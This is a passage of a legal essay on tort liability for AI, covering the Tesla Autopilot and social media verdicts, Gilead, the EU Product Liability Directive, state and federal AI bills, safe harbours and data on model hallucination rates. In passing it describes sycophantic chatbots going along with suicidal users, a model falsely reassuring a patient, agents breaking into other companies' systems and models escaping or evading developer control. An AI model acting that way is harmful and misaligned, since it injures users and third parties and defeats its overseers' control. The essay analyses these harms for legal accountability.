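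In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded the plaintiffs $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and that Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict six months later. Dividing responsibility this way makes sense if a driver's inattention is one of the dangers a driver-assistance system should guard against. An AI developer can expect the same response if it argues that a user should have checked the model's work.

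Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in the summer of 2026. In a brief supporting Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged the court not to impose a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". That is partly an argument from custom. It is persuasive if the features were untested or impractical, but much less so if carmakers simply hadn't installed them.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also supports Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the verdict stands, he and two other attorneys general want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, or about $128 million on the figures above. Less than six weeks earlier, Uthmeier had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was a dangerous product (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*).

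The March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube was about design too, but the jury did not have to decide whether their apps were products. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had rejected the strict product liability claims in 2023 and let the negligence claims continue. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said she became addicted to the apps as a child. According to Good Morning America, jurors sided with her ten to two on every question about negligence and failure to warn. Fortune (2026) reports that they awarded her $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

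In June Kuhl denied a new trial and rejected the companies' Section 230 defence, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (The American Bazaar, 2026). Both companies have appealed. If the verdict survives, it will be a good example of a jury rejecting an industry custom, since endless scrolling and autoplay are common on social media.

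Most of the other cases have produced settlements, which reveal little about the law. *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (Bloomberg Government) reports more than 6,000 lawsuits over four years. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). A second Los Angeles trial, over features such as endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, was due to begin that autumn (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*). Meta settled during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

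### When the product is not defective

The plaintiffs in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* had taken TDF, an HIV drug that saved many lives but allegedly damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth. They conceded that TDF was not defective, but made the more unusual argument that its maker, Gilead, had been negligent in delaying a safer drug called TAF.

Gilead had stopped developing TAF in 2004, after a two-week trial in which 20 people took it. The company resumed work in 2010 and won approval in 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired. The patients alleged that Gilead had delayed TAF to make as much money as possible from both drugs. Gilead denied knowing in 2004 that TAF was safer.

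In August 2026 the California Supreme Court ruled for Gilead in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026). Justice Groban applied the *Rowland* factors and found no duty of care. He reasoned that a company can't know from early trials that a new drug is safer, so it can't foresee that delaying the drug will hurt anyone. Whether a patient would have avoided injury also depended on later trials, the drug regulator and her doctor. He worried that such claims might discourage companies from studying backup drugs. Ramakrishnan has a similar concern that liability discourages AI developers from looking for risks.

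The majority did not decide whether the maker of a non-defective product can ever be negligent, though Groban expressed "substantial doubt" that California law recognises a general duty of care over drug development decisions. Chief Justice Guerrero would have held that a plaintiff must always prove a defect. Justice Evans dissented, accusing the majority of giving drug companies "sweeping immunity".

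Suppose a developer has a new model that handles suicidal users much better than its old one, but keeps selling the old one for six months, and a user dies. After *Gilead*, the user's family would be unwise to sue over the delay alone. It would be better to claim that the old model was defective, using the new one as the alternative design. Groban pointed out that patients can still bring this kind of claim against drug companies.

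The developer's position would also differ from Gilead's. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* stresses that the court's reasoning depends heavily on TAF having been neither fully tested nor approved. In the United States, an AI developer generally doesn't need a regulator's approval to release a safer model, and no doctor has to prescribe it. But the comparison with TAF would be fair if the new model had barely begun testing.

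Meta might cite *Gilead* in its appeal, because K.G.M.'s jury decided whether the company was negligent, not whether Instagram was a defective product. She has a good answer, since she never conceded that the app was safe and Groban wrote that the decision does not affect ordinary negligent design claims.

### The European Union's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't require an injured person to prove fault. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

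If the methotrexate patient lived in Lyon and her pharmacy's chatbot had gone on the market in January 2027, she could sue the company that made the chatbot and also the developer of the underlying model, as the maker of a defective component. She would have to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning, and the needs of its intended users. A product isn't defective merely because a better version exists, so a later update alone would not prove her case.

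She would normally have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- the developer fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
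- an obvious malfunction caused the injury during reasonably foreseeable use

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that whichever is to be presumed is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The new EU directive's main defence based on foreseeability is that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Individual countries may restrict this defence, which is already narrow. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar defence in the old directive as referring to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not to the industry's safety practices. A developer therefore can't avoid liability by proving that its rivals missed the danger too. Under the new directive, knowledge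 gained while the product remains within the manufacturer's control also counts, which is likely to matter for a chatbot that the developer hosts and updates.

The patient's biggest difficulty may be *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a case from Austria in which a newspaper's health column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a painful reaction. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes information from the definition of a product. The developer will argue that a wrong dose is only information. The patient can reply that the software malfunctioned when it produced the answer, whereas nothing was wrong with the newspaper itself. Her argument seems better, but the Court of Justice may have to rule on it.

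### Which regime fits AI

In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and she couldn't show what the bottler had done wrong. The California Supreme Court let the jury infer negligence from the explosion. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win but thought it would be more honest to hold the manufacturer strictly liable. Scholars now disagree about AI along similar lines.

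Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, favour product liability in suitable cases. Lawyers may never discover why a model gave a particular answer, but a jury can still judge its design by comparing its behaviour with that of a safer alternative. Abraham and Sharkey would apply different rules to different kinds of AI and harm, including negligence and, in some settings, strict liability.

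Ramakrishnan argues that product liability is a poor fit for much of what developers do, including storing model weights, releasing open models and using models internally. If thieves steal badly guarded weights and use them in a cyberattack, for example, the developer has not sold anyone a product. Abraham and Sharkey can answer that negligence would still cover such cases. But their approach creates disputes over classification, since a single model may run a chatbot, a coding agent and a medical device. They accept that it is an open question whether courts can apply such varied rules to what looks like one technology.

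In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Gabriel Weil prefers strict liability for advanced AI. Negligence law works best when a plaintiff can name a precaution the developer failed to take. It rarely deals with whether a company should have trained or released a model at all, so a careful developer can expose strangers to serious danger without paying for the harm that results. Strict liability would make the company pay and give it a reason to use what it knows about its model, even if no court could learn it.

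Existing law offers only a narrow way to do this. Under the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Developers would point out that more than a billion people use AI. The fact that only a few companies build the most capable models may not help the plaintiff, because the Restatement's commentary treats power lines as in common use although few companies run them.

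Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability does not account for the benefits of AI to people who don't pay for it. Suppose a developer expects a $10 million profit from a model and $30 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. If the model would bring outsiders $100 million in benefits, releasing it would leave society $80 million better off. A strictly liable developer would expect to lose $20 million and would withhold the model, whereas under negligence it would release it. But if the benefits to outsiders were only $5 million, society would lose $15 million, and negligence law would probably still allow the release. A supporter of strict liability can also argue that governments could subsidise useful models instead of leaving victims to bear the cost.

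Strict liability also works less well when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer worth $30 billion can spend $5 million to halve a two-in-10,000 annual chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The precaution prevents $10 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it would cut the developer's expected liability by only $3 million, because the developer can't lose more than it owns. Under negligence, the precaution could remove the developer's liability, saving it $6 million, so it would have a reason to pay. The economist Steven Shavell identified this advantage of negligence in 1986. The advantage depends on plaintiffs being able to prove carelessness. If they succeeded only half the time, the saving would fall to $3 million. Weil would address insolvency by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe, even if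 the developer was not malicious or reckless.

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make carelessness easier to prove, much as the majority did in *Escola*. He would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's clearly flawed behaviour. This adapts product liability's malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect from an accident that ordinarily happens only when something is wrong with the product. The proposal covers behaviour that is closely analogous to a crime or intentional tort, or that clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect. The methotrexate answer might qualify if the developer had offered the model for use in pharmacies.

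The weakness in this proposal is that a single failure by a language model is less evidence of carelessness than an exploding soft-drink bottle. Most bottles don't explode, but every language model sometimes gives a bad answer, however carefully its developer trained it. Ramakrishnan does limit the inference to flagrant behaviour, and the developer can still show the jury its tests and safeguards. His proposal is also milder than the EU's presumption about obvious malfunctions, which requires the court to find a defect unless the developer rebuts it.

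## How statutes and bills change the tests

Judges made most of the rules described so far, and legislatures can change them. Ramakrishnan calls the existing regulation of AI development "anemic" and expects tort law to be the main way of governing it until that changes. Since 2025, however, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models (the most capable ones), and members of Congress have proposed several more. Some of these measures describe what careful developers do. Others remove a defence, give injured people a new claim, or protect developers that follow an approved standard.

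### Breaking a statute and obeying one

A statute can decide a negligence case even if it gives the injured person no right to sue. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy at night without lights died in a collision with a car. New York law required lights, and Judge Cardozo held that leaving them off without an excuse was negligence in itself and that the jury had no power to forgive it. Lawyers call this negligence per se. The plaintiff still has to prove causation and injury, but not what a reasonable person would have done.

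The rule applies only if the legislature meant to prevent this type of accident and to protect people like the victim. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner ignored an order to keep animals in pens, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the order was meant to stop the spread of disease, so the claim failed. States differ on how much a violation proves. California presumes negligence, but the defendant can rebut this by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done. In some other states, a violation is only evidence of negligence.

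Obeying a statute helps a defendant less than breaking one hurts it. Under section 16 of the Third Restatement, a jury can find a defendant negligent even if the defendant complied with every relevant statute. Legislators usually set a minimum and can't anticipate every situation, so a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be careless. Similarly, a developer could file every report that California requires and still be negligent for releasing a chatbot that it knew got drug doses wrong. A legislature can make compliance a complete defence, but it normally has to do so clearly.

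### Laws that write down the standard

California came close to putting the negligence standard into an AI statute. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It listed four considerations for judging that care, which were "relevant but not conclusive":

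- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risk

The third consideration is industry custom, which the bill gave about the same weight as Holmes did. The bill also specified whose custom counts by comparing a developer only with others at its own level. The fourth consideration would have helped companies that test thoroughly, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages testing.

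Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous in some settings. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, had called an early version an important first step but argued that the creators of frontier models should be strictly liable.

California then turned to disclosure with SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's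 control. Developers must explain how they take account of recognised standards and the industry's agreed best practices. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 gives plaintiffs better evidence, because a published framework shows which dangers a company had considered and an expert can compare it with rivals' frameworks. Under *Gilson*, New York's decision about internal rules, a company that breaks its own rules can argue that they required more than reasonable care. But in California, SB 53 now makes failing to follow a published framework a violation of statute as well.

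That violation wouldn't help the methotrexate patient much. Her injury is too small and ordinary to be the kind of catastrophe the legislature had in mind, so her position resembles that of the sheep's owner. Someone hurt in a cyberattack that injured 60 people would have a better argument for negligence per se. The developer would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general, but courts often borrow a standard from a statute that creates no private claim. A bigger drawback is that making promises enforceable gives a company a reason to promise less.

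New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's SB 53. The law requires developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports could become important evidence of foreseeability, because a developer that has told the state about an escaped agent can't later claim that such escapes were unimaginable.

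### A law that removes the autonomy defence

California's AB 316, also in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This rules out the argument that a system's conduct could be a superseding cause because the system learns.

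AB 316 preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. In the stove example, the developer couldn't tell a California jury that it owes nothing because the agent chose to turn on the ring, and the pharmacy couldn't use the same defence for its chatbot. The developer could still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to use a stove as a heater. The two arguments rely on much the same facts, so judges will have to watch for defendants presenting the first as the second. The plaintiff must still prove the same elements, and the statute's main effect is probably to keep a distracting argument away from the jury.

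### Laws and bills that create a claim

**California's SB 243**, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. An operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

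If a child died after talking to a chatbot with no such protocol, the family now has little need to prove that the danger was foreseeable, because the legislature has already recognised it. The family can also argue negligence per se, since the statute protects users from this harm. But the statute requires operators to maintain a protocol, so one harmful conversation doesn't prove a violation. The rules for minors are narrower than negligence law in one respect, because they depend on what the operator knows about the user's age, whereas a negligence jury can also consider what the operator should have found out. The statute doesn't cover conversations before 2026, such as those in *Garcia* and the Raine case.

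A customer-service chatbot like the pharmacy's probably falls outside the definition, and companies have an interest in widening such exceptions. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

No federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The advocacy group wants Congress to impose a duty to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to minors and to make companies show their care by publishing evaluations. It notes that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The bankruptcy supports its case for rules that apply before anyone is hurt, since a right to sue is worth little against a company that can't pay.

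Senator Dick Durbin introduced the **AI LEAD Act** (*S. 2937*) in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It has not become law. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The last claim is based on strict liability, so it could succeed even if the developer had "exercised all possible care".

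Foreseeability would remain important under the bill. A plaintiff alleging careless design would have to show that a reasonable alternative could have reduced the foreseeable risks, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill states this requirement only for the careless design claim, so lawyers would probably argue over whether it also applies to the strict liability claim. A failure-to-warn claim would require proof that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it from the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer normally doesn't have to warn of an obvious danger, but the bill presumes that no danger is obvious to a user under 18.

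The bill would also put a stronger version of negligence per se into product law. A system that broke an applicable safety statute would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks the statute addressed. The court would consider compliance, but compliance would not be a defence in itself. Another provision would help the methotrexate patient by adopting the malfunction doctrine, which allows a defect to be inferred from the accident itself. A developer couldn't use its contract with the pharmacy to unreasonably limit its liability to her.

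The bill would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the injury happened earlier. Developers could fairly object to strict liability for decisions they made under different rules. Their objection to the careless-design claim is weaker, because negligence law already required them to take care.

In November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the main federal proposals with a Republican sponsor, and they released a discussion draft in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. "Unintended" covers far more than "unforeseeable". For example, a developer may know that its agent occasionally breaks into other companies' systems, even though it has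 done everything reasonable to stop it. If courts read the provision as requiring no fault, neither foreseeability nor custom would protect that developer. Because the provision covers actions against third parties, it would help outsiders more than users, who are parties to the conversation. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties are pushing to make both AI makers and users civilly and criminally liable for misuse.

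The Future of Life Institute has drafted model state bills, which have no force until a legislature adopts them. One of them, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (July 2026), would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous. This would avoid the argument that AI is in common use, which would probably defeat a strict liability claim at common law. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

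The definition includes the cumulative effect of one developer's models over 12 months, so it could cover 100 separate suicides. A family might then have to prove that the same company's models caused 99 other deaths, which would be harder than proving negligence in its own case. Developers of models that anyone can download would be liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release.

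The Future of Life Institute's other proposal, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would do more for someone like the methotrexate patient. It would make a model's outputs part of the product, whether or not anyone foresaw the particular output. This would remove the distinction in *Garcia* between an app's design and the ideas expressed in it, though a developer could still raise a First Amendment defense. Following an industry practice would not by itself defeat a claim.

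The same bill also addresses developers that prefer not to look for problems. Developers would have to keep their test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and if a company failed to produce them, a court could assume they were unfavorable to it. This rule handles missing records better than leaving the patient to guess what they contained. It does less about tests that nobody ran, although the court would also have to consider whether the testing was reasonable.

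The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue under national negligence laws. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October.

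The new Product Liability Directive gives claimants similar help in suits over defective products, but claimants who must prove fault still rely on national rules. Fault-based claims include many over discrimination and over injuries caused by agents that a company is using internally. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that calls for liability legislation have been renewed after recent incidents with agents, some of which happened during testing and before any commercial release.

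### Shields for developers that follow a standard

Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they met certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. VentureBeat (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a transparency requirement. It would apply when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use a model in their work, on the theory that a well-informed professional can catch its mistakes. The shields vary greatly in what they ask for and what they protect:

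| Measure | What the developer must do | What it gets | Would it stop the methotrexate patient's suit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal bill, 2025) | Publish the model's specification and technical documentation | Immunity for errors made when a professional uses the model | No, because she asked the chatbot herself |
| SB 813 (California bill, 2025) | Get the model certified by a private body that the state has approved | A defence to injury claims, in the original version | Probably |
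| Texas's AI act (in force since January 2026) | Discover its own violation, for example through an internal review, while substantially following NIST's guidance | Protection from the attorney general's penalties | No |
| Ohio's Data Protection Act (2018) | Reasonably follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's | A defence to tort claims over data breaches | No |
| SB 3444 (Illinois bill, 2026) | Publish a safety protocol and transparency reports, and not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly | Immunity for harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | No, because her injury is too small |

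The Ohio law shows how a voluntary NIST framework can become a defence in a private lawsuit, although the law isn't about AI. The Texas law can't provide that defence because it protects companies only from penalties under the same act. It also protects a company that discovers a violation through red teaming, which gives developers a modest reason to look for problems.

The Illinois bill has almost the same threshold as the Future of Life Institute's model bill but the opposite effect. Under the Illinois bill, a developer could be liable for every death if its carelessness killed 20 people but owe nothing if it killed 200. The bill's supporters can argue that no company can insure against a catastrophe on that scale. That is a poor reason to excuse carelessness where it does the most harm, though it is a reason to cap damages or create a public compensation fund.

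The best argument for safe harbours is certainty. The developer in the earlier example has a $40 million detection system that prevents 30% of 20 serious injuries a year. The other 14 injuries still cause $168 million of harm. If juries wrongly blamed the developer for a quarter of them, it would pay $42 million a year despite having taken a worthwhile precaution. Research on hindsight suggests that such mistakes are a real danger. A safe harbour that required the system would remove that cost and might persuade a hesitant company to install the system. Insurers would also find the risk easier to price.

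A shield can have the opposite effect if the standard is low. Suppose the approved standard requires only the $5 million helpline message, although adding the full system would prevent another $60 million of harm for $35 million. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer that stopped at the helpline would risk paying for the injuries that the system would have prevented. A complete safe harbour would remove that risk, so the developer would save $35 million by stopping there. Courts would have to accept a custom that *The T.J. Hooper* allows them to reject.

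This is a serious risk in AI because the standards are young and general. NIST's framework doesn't mention drug doses, so if following it were a complete defence, the methotrexate patient could lose even though an affordable check would have caught the error. Developers may also choose the most lenient private certifier. State approval would help only if officials were willing to withdraw it.

Kierans and colleagues argue, from experience in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, that transparency can reduce responsible developers' exposure to liability. If so, careful companies already get some of the benefit of a safe harbour when they show a jury good records. A legislature could add to this protection without giving full immunity. For example, it could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care but let the plaintiff prove otherwise, and remove the presumption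 for dangers the developer knew about and the standard didn't cover. The certificate could also expire after a year, so a 2026 standard wouldn't protect a model sold in 2028. Developers would get less certainty than they want, but their protection would depend on whether they had dealt with the danger that injured the plaintiff.

### Whether Congress will override state law

Congress can preempt, or override, state law, and attempts to do so for AI date back to at least 2025. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute or a common law rule.

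The proposals continued in 2026 with a June draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a federal duty of care that would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could have asked developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. In negligence law, by contrast, nobody usually has to prove anything until someone has been hurt.

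Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would preempt some state AI laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the danger was imminent, foreseeable, and grave enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Foreseeability, which already limits what victims can claim after an accident, would then also limit what regulators could do to prevent one.

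Opponents of preemption have since gained ground. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged senators not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. Hashim and colleagues report that, as of 4 December, none of the three main frontier AI bills in Congress preempted stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). But the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

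If Congress does preempt state law, the statute's wording could decide whether negligence claims survive. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during a heart procedure. Federal law barred states from imposing any "requirement" on such devices that differed from the federal ones, and the US Supreme Court held that "requirement" included duties under negligence law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat's propeller killed a woman who had fallen overboard. The statute in that case barred a state "law or regulation", and the court held that her husband could still sue, partly because the statute also preserved common law liability. An AI bill that preempted state "requirements" could therefore end the methotrexate patient's claim, even if its sponsors meant to override only SB 53.

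Federal approval of a model wouldn't necessarily have the same effect. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The Supreme Court upheld her verdict even though the federal regulator had approved the drug's label, because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning on its own. A developer that remained free to add a dosing check after approval would be in much the same position.

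### The American Law Institute's draft principles

If legislatures leave most of these questions to judges, the American Law Institute's work may have more influence than any of the bills. In October 2024 its council approved a project on civil liability for AI. According to the institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, it is writing principles rather than a Restatement because there are too few court decisions to restate. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it won't directly help the customer defrauded by a sales agent.

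Mark Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are leading the drafting. In Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Geistfeld describes the aim as finding "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". He also discusses testing, monitoring and the growing importance of industry best practices. Advisers met in June 2026 to consider a draft, but the institute has not published a final version.

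The two men's articles suggest the likely direction, though they don't commit the institute. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability. Geistfeld argues that scholars who favour general strict liability overlook how much it would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance. He has also argued for reviving an older form of strict product liability, under which consumer expectations help to identify a malfunction. These views suggest that the institute's principles may keep foreseeability and custom in most cases but make it easier to sue over an obvious malfunction.

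The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among the project's participants, along with plaintiffs' lawyers, scholars and judges, including Carolyn Kuhl. The companies' lawyers know how developers test models, which few judges do, but their employers have a stake in how much weight the principles give to current practice. Courts don't have to follow the principles, but a judge who needs a jury instruction on testing or monitoring will have few other neutral sources, and Ballard Spahr expects courts to face these questions long before the final volume appears.

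## Applying the tests to false answers and harmful conversations

Lawyers in the current suits have to apply the existing tests to particular failures, whatever principles the institute adopts. Models invent facts. They also go along with users who are suicidal or deluded, partly because of sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. A court would ask the same questions about both failures, but the evidence is very different.

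### What developers knew about invented facts

No developer can plausibly call invented facts unforeseeable. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans asked models 817 questions that people often get wrong. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. OpenAI warned in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model "hallucinates" facts. Three months later, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up.

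The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* recognised that a developer isn't careless just because it knows its model can make mistakes. The plaintiff still has to name a precaution, and OpenAI's own research suggests one, which is to change how tests are scored. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that standard tests train models to guess when they are unsure. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. If a wrong answer lost three points, a model would gain by answering only when it was more than 75% sure. Changing the scoring is inexpensive, but the model would then answer fewer questions.

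### Whether lower guessing rates prove a safer design

In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often each leading model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know, counting only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. The rates ranged from 4% to 59%.

| Model | Guessing rate | Share of GPT-6.2 Astra's wrong guesses that this rate would avoid |
|---|---|---|
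| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 15% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 93% |

The last column matters for factual cause. Suppose Astra had told the methotrexate patient to take her tablets daily because it didn't know the right dose. A version that guessed as rarely as Argon would have avoided about 55 of every 59 wrong guesses, so it would more likely than not have spared her the wrong advice. A version that guessed as often as Opus 5.5 probably wouldn't have. This calculation assumes that the safer version wouldn't know the same facts either, and it doesn't apply if the model knew the right dose but gave the wrong one by mistake.

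OpenAI could answer that the rates reflect a trade-off. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses incorrectly on half of the rest, while a second answers 40 correctly and guesses incorrectly on 4% of the rest. The second model gives about 18 fewer wrong answers but also 20 fewer right ones. Some customers would reasonably prefer the first.

Judging by OpenAI's own figures, the loss from caution can be much smaller than that. In 2025 it compared two of its small models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined about half the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong, which is almost two-thirds fewer wrong answers for a loss of two percentage points in accuracy.

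Developers can evidently choose how readily their models guess, which weakens the defence OpenAI's expert offered in *Walters*, that every major model invents facts. But frequent guessing isn't careless in every product. A novelist loses little from a wrong guess, whereas a pharmacy customer who is told "I don't know" can ask the pharmacist. The patient's best argument is therefore that a developer selling to pharmacies should have made its model decline to give a dose when its confidence was low. She would also need measurements from when the developer supplied the model.

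### A pastor's diagnosis

A Florida pastor named Winters sued OpenAI in July 2026 over medical advice. The law firm ArentFox Schiff summarises his complaint in *AI in Health Care*. He began asking GPT-4o about his chronic health problems in June 2024. It allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan. He says it repeatedly assured him that his dizziness and groin tenderness were not serious, and used his religious beliefs to strengthen his trust. In July 2025 he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

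Winters cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, which acknowledged risks of "anthropomorphism and emotional overreliance", as evidence of what the company knew. Those risks concern users growing attached to a model, while his injury allegedly came from false reassurance. He can argue that misplaced trust makes false reassurance dangerous, but the long public record of models inventing facts is probably better evidence.

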